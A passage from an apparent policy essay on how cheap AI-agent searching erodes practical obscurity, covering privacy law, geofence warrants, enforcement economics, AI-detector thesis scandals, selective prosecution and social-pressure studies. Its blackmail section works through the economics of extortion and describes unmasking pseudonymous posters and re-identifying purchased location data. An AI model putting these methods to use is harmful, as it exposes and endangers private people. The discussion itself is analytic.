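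Yet the rule may well outlast the fact. Stevens wrote that the interest in keeping rap sheets obscure "will always be high", which gives a lower court little room to say that it has shrunk. The result could be rather odd. The FBI would go on withholding its own summary while anyone could buy a private one assembled from the same courthouses. The private version would probably be worse, because the FBI matches records by fingerprint and an agent has to rely on names. (The FBI's were not perfect either. Stevens noted that rap sheets sometimes included information about other people with similar names.)

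### The press's objection

Charles Davis, who ran a freedom-of-information centre at the University of Missouri, reconsidered the doctrine as records moved online. In *Electronic Access to Information and the Privacy Paradox* (2001), he wrote that the ruling had "dramatically altered" requests that touch on privacy. The fullest complaint comes from the Reporters Committee, which lost the case. *Out of sight, out of bounds* (2009), in its magazine The News Media & The Law, describes how the decision spread in the twenty years after the ruling.

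Its basic objection is that the doctrine hides public records. Arrests are acts of government, and records of arrests that never lead to a prosecution can show how officials decide which cases to drop and who is jailed without a conviction. Under Stevens's test, a requester who wants records that name a living person must show that the records would reveal something about the government, which is hard to do without having seen them. The Associated Press had this problem when it asked for the clemency petition of John Walker Lindh, an American imprisoned for aiding the Taliban. The government cited his privacy, and the news agency lost its lawsuit.

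Some courts have also used circular reasoning. In one case, a man requested documents that he had obtained under the same Act several years before. The D.C. Circuit refused him, partly because he had not shown that they were still freely available, and presumably they were not, since he was asking for them. By that logic, requesting a record is evidence that it is obscure, and so a reason to withhold it.

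State judges have used the idea too. In 2008 a New York court relied on the ruling when it held that a county had violated the rights of people arrested for drunk driving by publicising their arrests in press releases, even though the arrests were public under state law. In 2004 Utah's judges recommended putting court records online, although they wrote that practical obscurity might turn out to be "a quaint, Luddite notion" but preserved a delicate balance for the time being.

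The objection is strongest where the records concern the government's own conduct. It is weaker for Medico's rap sheet, which would have told readers about Medico rather than the government. But relying on the cost of searching to protect privacy also unfairly favors those with money, a point the magazine did not press. A large company vetting Medico could have hired people to search every courthouse in Pennsylvania, which a newspaper with one reporter could not have done. A cheap AI agent removes some of that unfairness, though it does not help with records that only an agency holds.

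### When following people was expensive

A similar argument about cost appears in the law on police searches. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and police generally need a warrant to search for evidence. Since 1967 the courts have said that a search happens when the government intrudes on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. When police gather information without a search, they need neither a warrant nor a reason.

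For a long time, the law left much practical obscurity unprotected. In 1983 the Supreme Court held that officers had not conducted a search when they used a radio beeper to help tail a car from Minnesota to Wisconsin, because anyone on the road could have seen where it went. Under the third-party doctrine, people had no reasonable expectation of privacy in what they voluntarily gave to a business. The Court applied this to bank records in 1976 and to dialled phone numbers in 1979.

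The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026, is the latest in a series of cases that have narrowed both rules. Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion reviews the earlier ones. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), police had tracked a car with a GPS device, and the Court decided the case on the narrow ground that attaching it was a trespass. But five Justices, in separate opinions, also thought that long-term tracking invaded privacy even on public roads. Justice Samuel Alito reasoned that before the digital age, following someone for a long period was "difficult and costly and therefore rarely undertaken", so people had come to expect that nobody was doing it.

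At roughly $50 an hour, keeping one officer behind a car around the clock costs about $1,200 a day, or $8,400 a week, before petrol or a second officer. Police would spend that much on few suspects. A GPS device can track the car continuously for a small fraction of the cost. In the terms used earlier, a high *C* had kept police from searching in all but the most serious cases, and Alito was prepared to say that a fall in *C* should matter under the Constitution.

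In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court based its ruling on how easily phone records let police trace people's past movements. Police investigating robberies of Radio Shack stores had ordered a phone company to turn over a week of records showing which cell towers a suspect's phone had used. The Court held that this was a search. Past records existed for everyone with a phone, so police no longer had to decide in advance whom to follow. They could reconstruct a week of someone's movements with, in the Court's words, "just the click of a button". The Court also declined to apply the third-party doctrine, reasoning that people cannot take part in modern life without a phone and so do not really choose to share their location. It left open whether police could look at less than a week without a warrant.

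### Chatrie and the geofence

On 20 May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, and took $195,000. Witness accounts and camera footage suggested that he had been talking on a phone. With no other leads, police obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to identify the phones inside a given area at a given time. Their warrant covered a circle with a 150-metre radius around the building.

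Google kept a record called Location History for users who turned it on. It logged a phone's position about every two minutes, to within about 20 metres, and could estimate which floor of a building the phone was on. The police got the data in three steps.

- Google handed over unnamed location data for everyone inside the circle during the hour around the robbery, which came to 19 people.
- Officers chose nine of them, and Google supplied two hours of their movements, inside and outside the circle.
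- Officers chose three of the nine, and Google gave their names.

One was Okello Chatrie, who had arrived about ten minutes before the robbery and left for a residential area straight after it. He later pleaded guilty. According to Alito, the evidence that followed could include a gun matching the one used, nearly $100,000 in bands with the teller's signature, and a confession. The police might well not have solved this violent crime any other way.

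The U.S. Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that the police had conducted a search. Kagan wrote for herself, Chief Justice John Roberts and Justices Sonia Sotomayor, Brett Kavanaugh and Ketanji Brown Jackson. She found Location History more revealing than the records in *Carpenter* because it produced 720 readings a day against 101 and let police reconstruct anyone's movements in any area "with no real effort". Officers had taken only two hours of data, but she considered this a convenience for them and hardly a limit on their power, since they could pick exactly the two hours they wanted from a complete record. She also thought it didn't matter that users had switched the feature on, since Google had prompted them repeatedly and had warned some that their phones would not "work correctly" without it.

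Her opinion also contains some evidence of what happens when investigating becomes easy. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. Crime could not have changed enough to explain that rise, and police still had to persuade a magistrate every time. Some of the rise surely came from departments learning about the technique from one another, so the figures cannot isolate the effect of cost. They also count warrants, not solved crimes, and Kagan noted some uncertainty about how often the method works. But they fit what the landlord's arithmetic predicts. Once checking everyone near a crime scene takes a form and a signature, police do it for cases that would never have justified a team of detectives.

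The growth stopped because Google began storing Location History on users' own devices in July 2025, a change that had little to do with judges. Google says it can no longer answer such warrants.

### Is cheapness the test?

Justice Neil Gorsuch voted with the majority but thought its reasoning was unsound. If an officer may tail Chatrie for two hours without conducting a search, he asked, why is it a search to learn the same thing from a computer? Kagan's answer is in effect that no officer was there to tail him. Before a robbery, the police have no reason to follow any particular passer-by, and they could never follow all of them. The database records their movements in advance, so the police can choose whom to trace afterwards. Gorsuch preferred to ask whose property the data was. Google's terms described it as the user's information and let the user edit, export or delete it, so he considered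 it one of the "effects" that the Fourth Amendment mentions by name, like a diary left with a friend.

Alito dissented, even though his words about cost in *Jones* had done so much to lead the Court to its decision. His position is more consistent than it looks, because his concern in *Jones* was long surveillance, and police could always have managed two hours. He also argued that Chatrie had chosen to use Location History, as most Google account holders had not, and that the circle centred on a public place. Justice Amy Coney Barrett agreed with him on these points, though she accepted *Carpenter* and did not object to the Court's taking the case. Justice Clarence Thomas joined only the part of the dissent in which Alito said that the Court should not be deciding the question, because Chatrie would almost certainly lose anyway and Google had made the technique obsolete.

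Alito most sharply criticized the line the majority drew. As he reads the opinion, all that matters now is whether a method uses technology that did not exist in "an earlier age" to give police location data easily. He doubted that this test could stay confined to location. Bank records, Amazon purchases, Google searches and payments on the app Venmo can be just as revealing, and police had no easy way to get most of them before either. Under the older cases, police still need no warrant for bank records. Alito would have left more of this to legislatures.

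Alito is right that the reasoning in *Carpenter* reaches further than its holding. If police violate the Constitution by learning with no real effort what once took great effort, the same objection applies to an agent that reads ten years of someone's purchases. He offers this as a reason to stop at *Carpenter*, but someone worried about cheap investigation could use it to argue for extending the decision.

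The Court left open whether the warrant was valid and sent that question back to the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit, which must decide whether, at each of the three steps, police had probable cause and the warrant described what they could take. Jackson and Sotomayor would have ruled that at least the second and third steps failed. The warrant gave officers no criteria for narrowing the 19 people to nine and then to three, and Jackson noted that officers first asked for further data on all 19 and cut the list only because Google insisted. Law360's *Ex-Judge, Law Profs Urge 4th Circ. To Limit Digital Warrants* reports that a former magistrate judge and a group of law professors have asked the appeals court to find the warrant too broad. Mealey's *4th Circuit Sets Argument In Remanded Geofence Warrant Case* (2026) reported in October that the court had scheduled a hearing.

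Chatrie himself will probably gain nothing from the ruling. *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), an analysis on the legal blog NC Criminal Law, predicts that judges will admit the evidence because the officers relied on a warrant in good faith. It expects the ruling to matter for the many other companies that log their customers' locations, such as Starbucks through its app. It leaves open whether police can write a valid geofence warrant at all, and how the ruling affects warrants requiring Google to identify who typed a particular search.

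### Buying the data instead

In *Chatrie* the police served a warrant on Google. None of the Justices considered what would have happened if the police had bought the data instead. A weather app could, for example, sell its users' locations to a data broker, and a police department could then buy a month's worth for the whole city.

The department's lawyers would say that buying the data is not a search. Near the start of her opinion, Kagan describes police as intruding on privacy when they "demand" location records, and a customer doesn't demand anything, since the broker can refuse the sale. But the formal holding covers police who "acquired" the data, and Kagan also wrote that people who do ordinary things on their phones are not sharing private information that companies can then freely pass on to the government. Her reasons concern what the police can find out and how little effort it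 takes them, and both are the same whether they get the data with a warrant or buy it. Treating a purchase as a search therefore seems to fit the opinion better, but no court is bound to read it that way yet. Under Gorsuch's approach, the answer might depend on the app's terms, because a user who has agreed that an app may sell their location data has a weaker claim to own it.

Purchases matter more when software can analyse what the police buy. A month of a city's movements is useless to a department that has nobody to go through it, the same bottleneck Schneier described for phone taps. A software agent could go through it and also work out the names, which Google supplied in *Chatrie*. Even the two hours of unnamed data in that case included trips to private homes. With a month of data, an agent could see where each phone spends the night and look up who lives there. A warrant would, at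 least in principle, have required a magistrate's approval before the police got those names, but police who buy the data and re-identify it don't need that approval.

### Posts that anyone can read

Heronlake's posts are harder to protect because Denise published them. The usual test is whether a person tried to keep something private. The beeper case suggests that police may look at whatever is in plain view, so an officer who reads a public forum is probably not conducting a search.

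*Jones* supports an argument the other way. Each of the car's movements was public too, but five Justices still thought that collecting all of them invaded privacy, because until then doing so would have been too expensive. The same argument could apply to an agent that combines heronlake's posts with Denise's other traces, since Denise did try to keep the link between the nickname and her name private. But people have to carry phones, whereas Denise chose to post on a forum and wanted strangers to read what she wrote. The Justices in *Chatrie* also relied heavily on the fact that people take their phones into homes and doctors' offices. Courts would have to extend that reasoning considerably to cover public posts, so police who use an agent to unmask heronlake can reasonably expect not to need a warrant.

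The Fourth Amendment restrains the government and people acting on its behalf, so it doesn't restrict private searchers. If a detective asked Denise's neighbour to investigate her, the detective might be conducting a search through the neighbour. But the Amendment wouldn't cover a neighbour who did it out of spite and then emailed the result to the police, or the landlord, the employer or the ex-partner acting on their own. Leaving amateurs out of the constitutional rules did little harm to privacy when a search took professional skill, but it does more harm when an amateur can buy an investigator's work for $16.

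### Publishing what the search finds

A legislature could try to fill this gap by restricting what private people do with the facts they dig up, but in the United States such a law would soon run into the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In the leading case, *Cox Broadcasting Corp. v. Cohn* (1975), the Supreme Court held that a state could not penalise a broadcaster for naming a crime victim whose name it had found in court records open to the public. The Court reasoned, in a passage the D.C. Circuit quoted in Medico's case, that privacy interests "fade" once information is on the public record, and that a state that puts it there "must be presumed" to have decided that this serves the public.

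Stevens did not think this settled Medico's case. In a footnote he read *Cox* as meaning that a person keeps some privacy interest in a public record, though a smaller one, and that someone who gets the facts from the record may still be entitled to publish them. So the FBI can refuse to disclose an arrest that a newspaper can report, because the government is free to keep its own summary to itself but has much less power over what other people say.

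If the landlord finds the 2011 complaint against Denise and posts it on a website for landlords, *Cox* clearly protects him, since the complaint is a true copy of an open court record. *Cox* less clearly protects a post that Denise is heronlake, because an agent worked that out and it appears in no public record. If the agent is wrong, the landlord loses the protection given to true statements, and the stranger he named as heronlake might be able to sue him for defamation. A defamation suit would do little for most of the people in the earlier example whom a screening firm linked to someone else's drinking, because the firm publishes nothing and they never learn why it turned them down.

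Judges have good reason to be wary here, because a law that kept Denise's settled debt hard to find but let a reporter expose the builder's lawsuits would require someone to decide which truths are worth telling. At the 1988 argument, a Justice objected to that, saying that the First Amendment rests on the idea that government should not rank information by how desirable it is. Europeans have accepted more of this kind of judgment, for instance by letting people ask search engines to delist some results about them.

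In the United States, the government has the most control before a record becomes public. A county can decide not to scan its old civil files, or to let people search them by case number but not by name, much as the police blotters could only be searched by date. Once the county has put Denise's complaint online under her name, it will have a hard time punishing anyone for repeating what the complaint says.

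## What happens to rules and penalties when every breach can be found?

Lawmakers, universities and employers set most of their penalties when they expected few rule-breakers to be caught. A penalty that seems reasonable when one offender in a hundred receives it can be too harsh when all of them do.

### The price of breaking a rule

The expected sanction for breaking a rule is the probability of being caught multiplied by the size of the penalty. A 1% chance of a $10,000 penalty is an expected sanction of $100. If investigators can find every breach and the penalty stays the same, the expected sanction rises to $10,000. A $100 penalty would then deter people about as much as the $10,000 penalty did before. The table shows what happens if a hundred people each break the rule once.

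| Chance of being caught | Penalty | People who pay | Total they pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10,000 | 1 | $10,000 |
| 100% | $10,000 | 100 | $1,000,000 |
| 100% | $100 | 100 | $10,000 |

The standard theory comes from the economist Gary Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*. He assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to get more out of it than out of anything else they could do with their time. He then asked how much enforcement is worth paying for, and answered by adding up what crime costs a society. With slightly different letters, his sum is

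*L* = *D* + *E* + *b* × *q* × *F* × *N*.

*D* is the harm the offences do, minus what offenders gain from them. *E* is the cost of catching and convicting offenders. The last term is the cost of punishing them, where *N* is the number of offences, *q* is the chance that an offence leads to a conviction, and *F* is the penalty. The factor *b* is what a punishment costs society for each dollar it costs the offender. It is about zero for a fine, because someone else receives the money, and more than one for prison, because the public also pays for the guards.

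If offenders care only about the expected sanction, which is the chance of being caught (*q*) times the penalty (*F*), the government can halve *q* and double *F* without changing the number of offences, the harm they do or the cost of punishment. Enforcement spending (*E*) falls because the government needs fewer police. Each further halving of *q* saves more, so the cheapest policy is to catch almost nobody and punish those few very harshly. Becker thought this might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries combined harsh sentences with a low chance of capture.

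He did not think real offenders were quite like that. People with experience of the courts commonly said that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity, and early estimates for seven serious crimes in the United States mostly agreed. In his model, this means that offenders enjoy risk, and the best policy then keeps both the chance of conviction and the penalty moderate. He also noted that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the penalty is extreme.

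Becker expected *E* to fall as technology improved, and gave fingerprinting, wiretapping and computers as examples. Rare, heavy penalties had the advantage of saving on *E*. If *E* is already small, that advantage is gone, but one unlucky offender is still punished for the other ninety-nine, and a wrongful conviction still ruins someone. A legislature that followed Becker's theory would cut penalties. It might not cut them all the way to $100, since cautious people fear a 1% chance of losing $10,000 more than a certain loss of $100, while people who enjoy risk fear it less.

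Penalties do not fall by themselves, though, and past breaches are a further problem. Someone who broke the rule in 2015 faced an expected penalty of $100. If an agent finds the breach in 2026, that person pays $10,000. The payment cannot deter a past breach, but it may warn other people that old breaches now come to light. Time limits on prosecution prevent such late penalties for many crimes, but an employer's code of conduct or a university's power to withdraw a doctorate often has no time limit.

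### Rules that assumed few people would be caught

Surden compares two ways of controlling speeding. Drivers can break a legal speed limit, at the risk of a fine that can grow with the offence, but they cannot exceed 100 miles per hour in a car whose computer prevents it. When detection is near-certain and nobody would willingly pay the penalty, a law works much more like the computer, even though the legislators who passed it meant only to put a price on speeding.

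Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015), in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, argue that this is a general problem because lawmakers probably wrote many rules expecting enforcement to take effort, so that officers would save it for cases that deserved it. In their own experiment, an automated system could have issued over 500 speeding tickets to a typical driver on a one-hour commute. The route never had more than two police cars, and often had none.

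The number 500 comes from how some of the programs counted violations. Practical Ethics, a blog at the University of Oxford, describes how the researchers recorded a car's speed with a sensor and asked 52 programmers, working separately, to write software that would issue the tickets. Some of the programs issued none, while others issued one for every reading above the limit, so a single drive could produce hundreds. If the sensor takes a reading every second, driving slightly too fast for ten minutes could count as one violation or 600. Nobody had needed to settle which, because an officer who pulls a driver over writes one ticket.

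Hartzog and colleagues divide enforcement into surveillance, analysis and action, and propose that whoever automates one of these should deliberately keep another slow by leaving it to people. If cameras detect speeding, for example, a person should review the cases and excuse a driver who was rushing someone to hospital. They also defend imperfect enforcement because some laws are unjust, and people have sometimes changed such laws by breaking them.

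In *Automated Regulatory Enforcement*, Van Doren describes a motorway near his home in Maryland with a posted limit of 55 miles per hour, where anyone driving that slowly would risk being hit from behind. He calls strict laws with little enforcement "optimal hypocrisy", because the activists who wanted the law are satisfied and everyone else keeps driving at 70.

Fresno, California, restricted when households could water their gardens, but its inspectors caught hardly anyone. In a field experiment, the economists Oliver Browne, Ludovica Gazze, Michael Greenstone and Olga Rostapshova randomly assigned some households to automated enforcement through their water meters. The share of households punished rose from 0.1% to 14%, violations fell by 17%, and water use fell by 3%. Raising the fines had little effect, consistent with the idea that certain punishment deters more than severe punishment.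 Complaints rose by 1,102%, and the city dropped the scheme.

Fresno could have kept the meters and relaxed the rule, or cut the fine to a few dollars. It did neither, which suggests that voters may object to reliable enforcement before anyone adjusts the penalty.

Dutch universities faced a similar problem in the autumn of 2026. The broadcaster RTL Nieuws ran master's theses from the past year through Pangram, a program that estimates how much of a text an AI wrote. According to *RTL* (2026), in Eindhoven University of Technology's news magazine Cursor, chatbots had written nearly 60% of the theses in part or in full. Коваленко (2026), in *Кожна п’ята магістерська робота написана чат-ботами?*, a Ukrainian summary of a Times Higher Education report, says that chatbots had contributed more than the students to one in five theses across twelve universities. The education minister, Rianne Letschert,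 called this fraud. The universities replied that a detector's result cannot establish whether a particular student cheated.

A flag is weaker than proof, and the rule is unclear too. Cursor's *AI use in a thesis is not always fraud, highest court rules* (2026) reports that the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, cleared one student whose thesis contained things an AI had made up, but was not as lenient with two others. An examination board could decide cases without a precise rule when it saw few students, but with a fifth of a graduating class under suspicion, somebody has to say what the rule forbids.

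*Intelligence Dissolves Privacy*, a 2026 forum post, describes three possible reactions to newly visible behaviour: acceptance, purging and pretended ignorance. A university, for example, can allow AI text that students declare, withdraw a fifth of its degrees, or avoid running the detector. The post argues for bringing the rules into line with what people do, at least for harmless conduct, because constant tracking would be intolerable on roads where the real speed limit is 20 miles per hour above the posted one. In a reply, a reader mentions James Halperin's novel *The Truth Machine*, in which a perfect lie detector is invented and the government grants an amnesty for all past crimes. An amnesty would cover someone caught in 2026 for something done in 2015. It works best for breaches that hurt nobody, because a fraudster's victims would reasonably object.

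### Who decides whom to search?

Judging a breach fairly still takes time, even when detecting it takes almost none. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a university receives 5,000 theses a year, the detector flags 1,000 of them as mostly AI-written, and a fair hearing takes ten hours of staff time. Hearing every case would take 10,000 hours, or about six people working full time for a year. A university with one such person can hear about 170 cases, so someone must choose which ones. The human reviewer whom Hartzog and colleagues want to keep would prevent absurd results, but would also have a great deal of power over whose case goes forward.

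In an April 1940 speech reprinted by The Jackson List (2026), Robert Jackson, then US Attorney General, told federal prosecutors that, by his estimate, even ten times as many staff could not pursue every probable breach of federal law. He said that a local police force that strictly enforced the traffic laws would arrest half the drivers on any given morning. Prosecutors therefore have to choose their cases, which allows them to choose their defendants. With so many crimes on the books, he said, a prosecutor has a fair chance of finding a technical violation by almost anyone. Jackson saw the danger in "picking the man and then searching the law books" for something to charge him with.

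Suppose there are ten kinds of rule that an ordinary person might break, such as tax rules, building permits and the terms of a lease, and that the chance of a findable breach is 20% for each. If these chances are independent, the chance that someone has no findable breach is 0.8^10, or about 11%, so about 89% of people have at least one. Someone who searches ten rivals will expose about nine of them, and every accusation will be true. Searching ten friends would expose about as many.

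In 1940 only someone with investigators to spare could do this. When a search costs a few dollars, a business rival or an angry neighbour can do it too, though someone else has to impose the penalty.

The work of Stefan Weber, an Austrian "plagiarism hunter", gives an idea of what this looks like. In August 2026 he accused Felor Badenberg, Berlin's senator for justice, of copying in her doctoral thesis, a month before a state election in which she was running for the Christian Democrats. ntv's *Berlins Justizsenatorin stellt sich Plagiatsvorwürfen* (2026) reported that she was cooperating and that the university was examining the thesis. In Pforzheimer Zeitung's *Warum Berlins Justizsenatorin ihre Doktorarbeit prüfen lässt* (2026), she says she wrote it to the best of her knowledge and conscience. In May, Weber's *Mario Voigt hat zu seiner Doktorarbeit die Unwahrheit gesagt* (2026) had alleged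 125 further plagiarised passages by Voigt, another Christian Democrat, and signs of falsified sources.

Weber may be right about either of them, and voters have good reason to care whether a justice minister cheated. He does not seem to choose by party, since in 2021 he targeted a book by Annalena Baerbock, the Greens' candidate for chancellor. But an accuser can publish in a day what a university may take months to judge, and can time it so that people vote before the university decides. And unless someone checks the other candidates' theses just as thoroughly, voters can't tell whether Badenberg's is any worse than theirs.

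AI-writing detectors can make comparisons fairer when they are run on everyone. *AI Use in STEM and Philosophy Dissertations* (Weinberg, 2026) describes a working paper by Daniel Gross, Dror Shvadron and Hansen Zhang, who checked the abstracts of nearly every US doctoral dissertation in science and engineering from 2019 to 2026. They found no AI writing before 2023, but found it in 29% of dissertations filed in 2026. Because they checked almost everyone, their result is evidence about doctoral students in general. But a hiring committee member who dislikes one of those 2026 graduates could run a detector on that person's dissertation alone, with roughly a three in ten chance of a hit, and present any hit to the committee as a scandal.

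The rates can be far higher for some kinds of text. Hemmer's *AI detectors flag theses as heavily AI-generated* reports that Pangram flagged almost 70% of the text in the literature reviews of a sample of economics bachelor's theses from the University of Amsterdam. Anyone who wanted to embarrass one of those students could probably do it by running the thesis through a detector.

### Blackmail

Some people who find a breach would rather sell their silence than report it. Blackmail is a demand for money or a favour in return for not revealing something, and it can be treated as a market. The blackmailer has to do the search and risk prison, and a sensible victim will pay no more than they would lose by being exposed.

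The dossiers described earlier cost $100 each, and 27% of the volunteers who read theirs thought it could do serious harm, so a harmful finding would cost a blackmailer roughly $370 ($100 ÷ 0.27). If a person had done the same work for $1,500, each harmful finding would have cost more than $5,500. Suppose one victim in five pays $2,500, so that a finding earns $500 on average. The blackmailer then loses about $5,000 per finding at the old price and makes about $130 at the new one. The old price helps explain why most blackmailers used to be people who already knew the secret, such as former lovers and employees, or who had picked a rich target.

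Mistakes also matter less to a blackmailer than to most searchers. In the earlier example of the tenant-screening firm, 101 of 146 matches to the drinking forum were wrong. A blackmailer could write to all 146 people. Most of the 101 would be puzzled and ignore the message, while the 45 who had posted there would recognise themselves. The blackmailer would not need to check the matches first, because an anxious reply would confirm one.

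On the other hand, cheap searching makes a blackmailer's silence worth less. Suppose exposure would cost Denise $5,000. If only one person could find out that she was heronlake, that person's silence might be worth nearly $5,000 to her. If there is a 70% chance that somebody else will find out and tell people anyway, it is worth at most $1,500. Victims are therefore probably most vulnerable to blackmail in the next few years, while a determined stranger can search cheaply but most people who know the victim haven't thought to.

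Blackmailers also still risk prison, and every demand they make gives the police a lead. Some officials, however, can apply the same pressure legally. Critics of surveillance worry that police will threaten witnesses with unrelated minor charges to make them cooperate, which becomes easier when police can find a minor charge against any witness. Officials seldom need to mention money, because they want testimony, a vote, or for somebody to stop asking questions.

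### The case for more searching

Only governments, large companies and the rich have ever been able to afford expensive investigations. The science-fiction writer David Brin argued in *The Transparent Society* (1998) that laws against looking would mostly restrict everyone else, because the powerful would find ways around them. He asked readers to imagine two cities with cameras on every lamp post. In one, only the police can see the pictures. In the other, any citizen can see them, and there are cameras inside the police station too. Brin preferred the second city and called its principle reciprocal transparency, meaning that anyone who watches others must let others watch them.

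AI agents make this more practical than it was in 1998. The landlord can look into Denise for $3, but she can find out for the same price whether former tenants have sued him for keeping their deposits. A local newspaper with one reporter can look into every member of the council, and the customers of the builder with four company names can find each other.

The best evidence that looking for breaches reduces them comes from audits of public spending. In 2003 Brazil's federal government began choosing municipalities by lottery, auditing their use of federal funds and publishing the findings. The economists Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan compared towns audited shortly before the 2004 elections with equally corrupt towns audited afterwards. Voters who had seen the findings were less likely to re-elect corrupt mayors, especially in towns with a local radio station to report them. In a later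 study with Eric Avis, they found that an earlier audit reduced later corruption by 8% and raised the chance of legal action by 20%. They attributed most of the reduction to officials' fear of legal and other consequences besides losing an election.

An 8% reduction is modest, and a trial in Indonesia suggests this is because audits don't always lead to punishment and people shift their misconduct to whatever isn't checked. Benjamin Olken told some villages that government auditors would certainly inspect their road projects, when the usual chance was 4%. Missing spending fell by eight percentage points, but a good deal of money still disappeared. Villages that expected an audit also gave more of the jobs to officials' relatives, which an auditor checking receipts would not notice.

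Supporters of surveillance also have an answer to Jackson's worry. *Policing in a Democracy Without Privacy* predicts that constant recording, by private people as well as the government, will largely solve the problem of police discretion, and questions whether legislatures and review boards could write rules that work as well. *Intelligence Dissolves Privacy* likewise argues that people with access to bulk surveillance should be subject to it. If a police force logged every search its officers made, an AI agent could read the whole log each night and flag an officer who kept looking up an ex-girlfriend. The law professor William Simon responds to the objection that, because everyone breaks the law sometimes, more surveillance means too much enforcement of petty rules. He replies that people could make this kind of slippery-slope argument against virtually any law enforcement.

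Simon's reply is fair up to a point, but scale matters, because a detective who needs a week for each case cannot go very far down the slippery slope.

Bruce Schneier argued against Brin in 2008 that two people who can watch each other are still unequal if one has power over the other. Denise may discover that her landlord doesn't return deposits, but she needs a flat and he has a hundred other applicants. Her discovery would help her more if tenants shared what they found and he had trouble filling the flat as a result.

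The Brazilian audits also had safeguards that a private search lacks. A lottery chose the towns, so no mayor could claim that an enemy had picked him, and the results were evidence about towns in general. The auditors followed a common procedure and examined how officials had spent public money. Copying the lottery could bring the benefits of audits without Jackson's problem. For example, a parliament could check the theses of all its members, or of fifty drawn at random, and publish every result on the same day.

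The auditors also had a legal right to see the town's accounts and receipts. An AI agent searching the open web has no such right, so it can read three hundred posts by heronlake but not an invoice in a mayor's filing cabinet. Until the law gives citizens access to such records, easier searching will expose Denise more than it exposes the mayor.

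## Does being seen make people behave better?

The Brazilian mayors who became less corrupt after an audit were mainly afraid of legal consequences. A neighbour with a cheap search tool can't prosecute anyone but can tell other people, who may respond with social sanctions, meaning penalties imposed without a court, such as shaming, dismissal or exclusion. If fear of social sanctions makes people behave better, losing practical obscurity has a benefit.

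Field studies of voting, taxes and sex crimes suggest that being seen sometimes makes people behave better. The effect seems strongest on people who can easily restore their good name, and exposure may make behavior worse when people can't restore it at all.

### Voters, debtors and taxpayers

In Michigan, as in most American states, public records show whether a person voted, though not for whom. Few people check whether their neighbours voted. Gerber, Green and Larimer (2008), in *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout*, tested what happens when checking takes no effort. Before the August 2006 primary election, they sent 80,000 households one of four versions of a letter and compared them with about 100,000 households that got no letter. Turnout in the comparison group was 29.7%.

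- A reminder that voting is a civic duty raised turnout by 1.8 percentage points.
- The same reminder, with a note that researchers would be studying the household's turnout, raised it by 2.5 points.
- A list showing whether each member of the household had voted in recent elections raised it by 4.9 points.
- A list that also showed whether the neighbours had voted, with a promise to send everyone an updated list after the election, raised it by 8.1 points.

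The last letter persuaded about one in nine people who would otherwise have stayed at home. Neighbours could already have looked up everything in it, so the gain came from making public facts easy to see.

It was a low-turnout election, and many people needed only a small push to vote. *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout in the United States*, from J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in field trials, reports that the effect faded over time, perhaps partly because the historic 2008 presidential contest overshadowed it. People can respond to social pressure and still resent it. Many of the households that received their neighbours' records rang the number on the letter to ask to be taken off the mailing list.

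Governments use the same pressure on people who owe them money. By 2015, 23 American states had put the names and addresses of tax debtors online, and Bangalore has hired drummers to stand outside the homes of tax evaders. For *Shaming Tax Delinquents*, Perez-Truglia and Troiano (2015) wrote to 34,334 people on the lists of Kansas, Kentucky and Wisconsin, who owed between $250 and $150,000. Every letter explained that anyone could search the list. Some recipients read that theirs was the only household in the area to get a letter. Others read that nearby households had received one too, so their neighbours also knew the list could be searched.

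The second wording raised the share of debtors who had left the list ten weeks later by 2.1 percentage points, from a base of about 10%, among the quarter who owed least (up to about $2,270). It had no detectable effect on anyone who owed more. To get off the list, a debtor had to pay everything or agree a plan to do so, so someone who values their neighbours' respect at $500 would pay a $250 debt to keep it, but not a $150,000 one. Because interest, unlike embarrassment, grows with the debt, a reminder of the interest rate raised payment by 0.7 points whatever the size of the debt.

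These figures probably understate the lists' effect, because they leave out people who paid earlier to avoid being listed. Everyone in the experiment was already on a list, and the debtors in Kentucky had owed the money for 2.7 years on average.

Norway's tax lists, which show everyone's income and tax, have been open since the nineteenth century. For a long time people had to visit an office to read them, except in places where local groups sold printed catalogues. In 2001 newspapers put the lists online, where anyone could search them by name. The economists Erlend Bø, Joel Slemrod and Thor Thoresen studied business owners, who have some room to understate their income, and found that their reported income then rose by about 3% more in places without the old catalogues than in places with them.

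Online access to tax records also did harm that doesn't show up in tax receipts. In a later study, Perez-Truglia found that it widened the gap in happiness between richer and poorer Norwegians by 29%. People were looking up friends and colleagues as well as suspected tax cheats. Since 2014 Norwegians have been able to see who looked them up, and searches fell by almost 90%, apparently because people also search less when others can see them doing it.

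Exposure can also discourage good conduct if it reveals something else about the person. Manwaring and Tanner (2024) point out that owing property tax shows that a person owns property. Where relatives expect a share of any wealth, publicly thanking taxpayers can make paying more expensive, because relatives learn whom to ask for money.

### Exposure that never ends

American laws on sex offenders let researchers compare telling the police with telling everyone. Registration laws require people convicted of sex offences to give the police their current address, and notification laws make that information public. The economists J. J. Prescott and Jonah Rockoff studied reported sex offences in fifteen states as the two kinds of law came into force at different times.

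Registration reduced reported offences by roughly 13% for a register of average size. The drop was concentrated among victims an offender was likely to know, such as neighbours and acquaintances, which makes sense if the police were using the register to find suspects. Notification appeared to deter people who were not on a register, but this benefit was smaller in states with larger registers. Prescott and Rockoff inferred from this pattern that notification probably made registered offenders more likely to offend again. They could not test this directly because their data did not show which crimes registered people had committed.

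The likely explanation is that people already rejected by neighbours, landlords and employers have less to lose by committing another crime, while people not yet on the register still have a reputation to protect. The tax debtors fit this explanation too, because the letter got a response from those who could clear their names for a few hundred dollars but not from those who owed tens of thousands.

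So exposing old lapses will do little to improve the person exposed. A non-voter can vote next time and a debtor can pay, but Denise settled her rent debt long ago, and nothing she does now will remove the complaint from the courthouse. Exposing the complaint can at most make other tenants more careful, while harming her.

### How crowds punish

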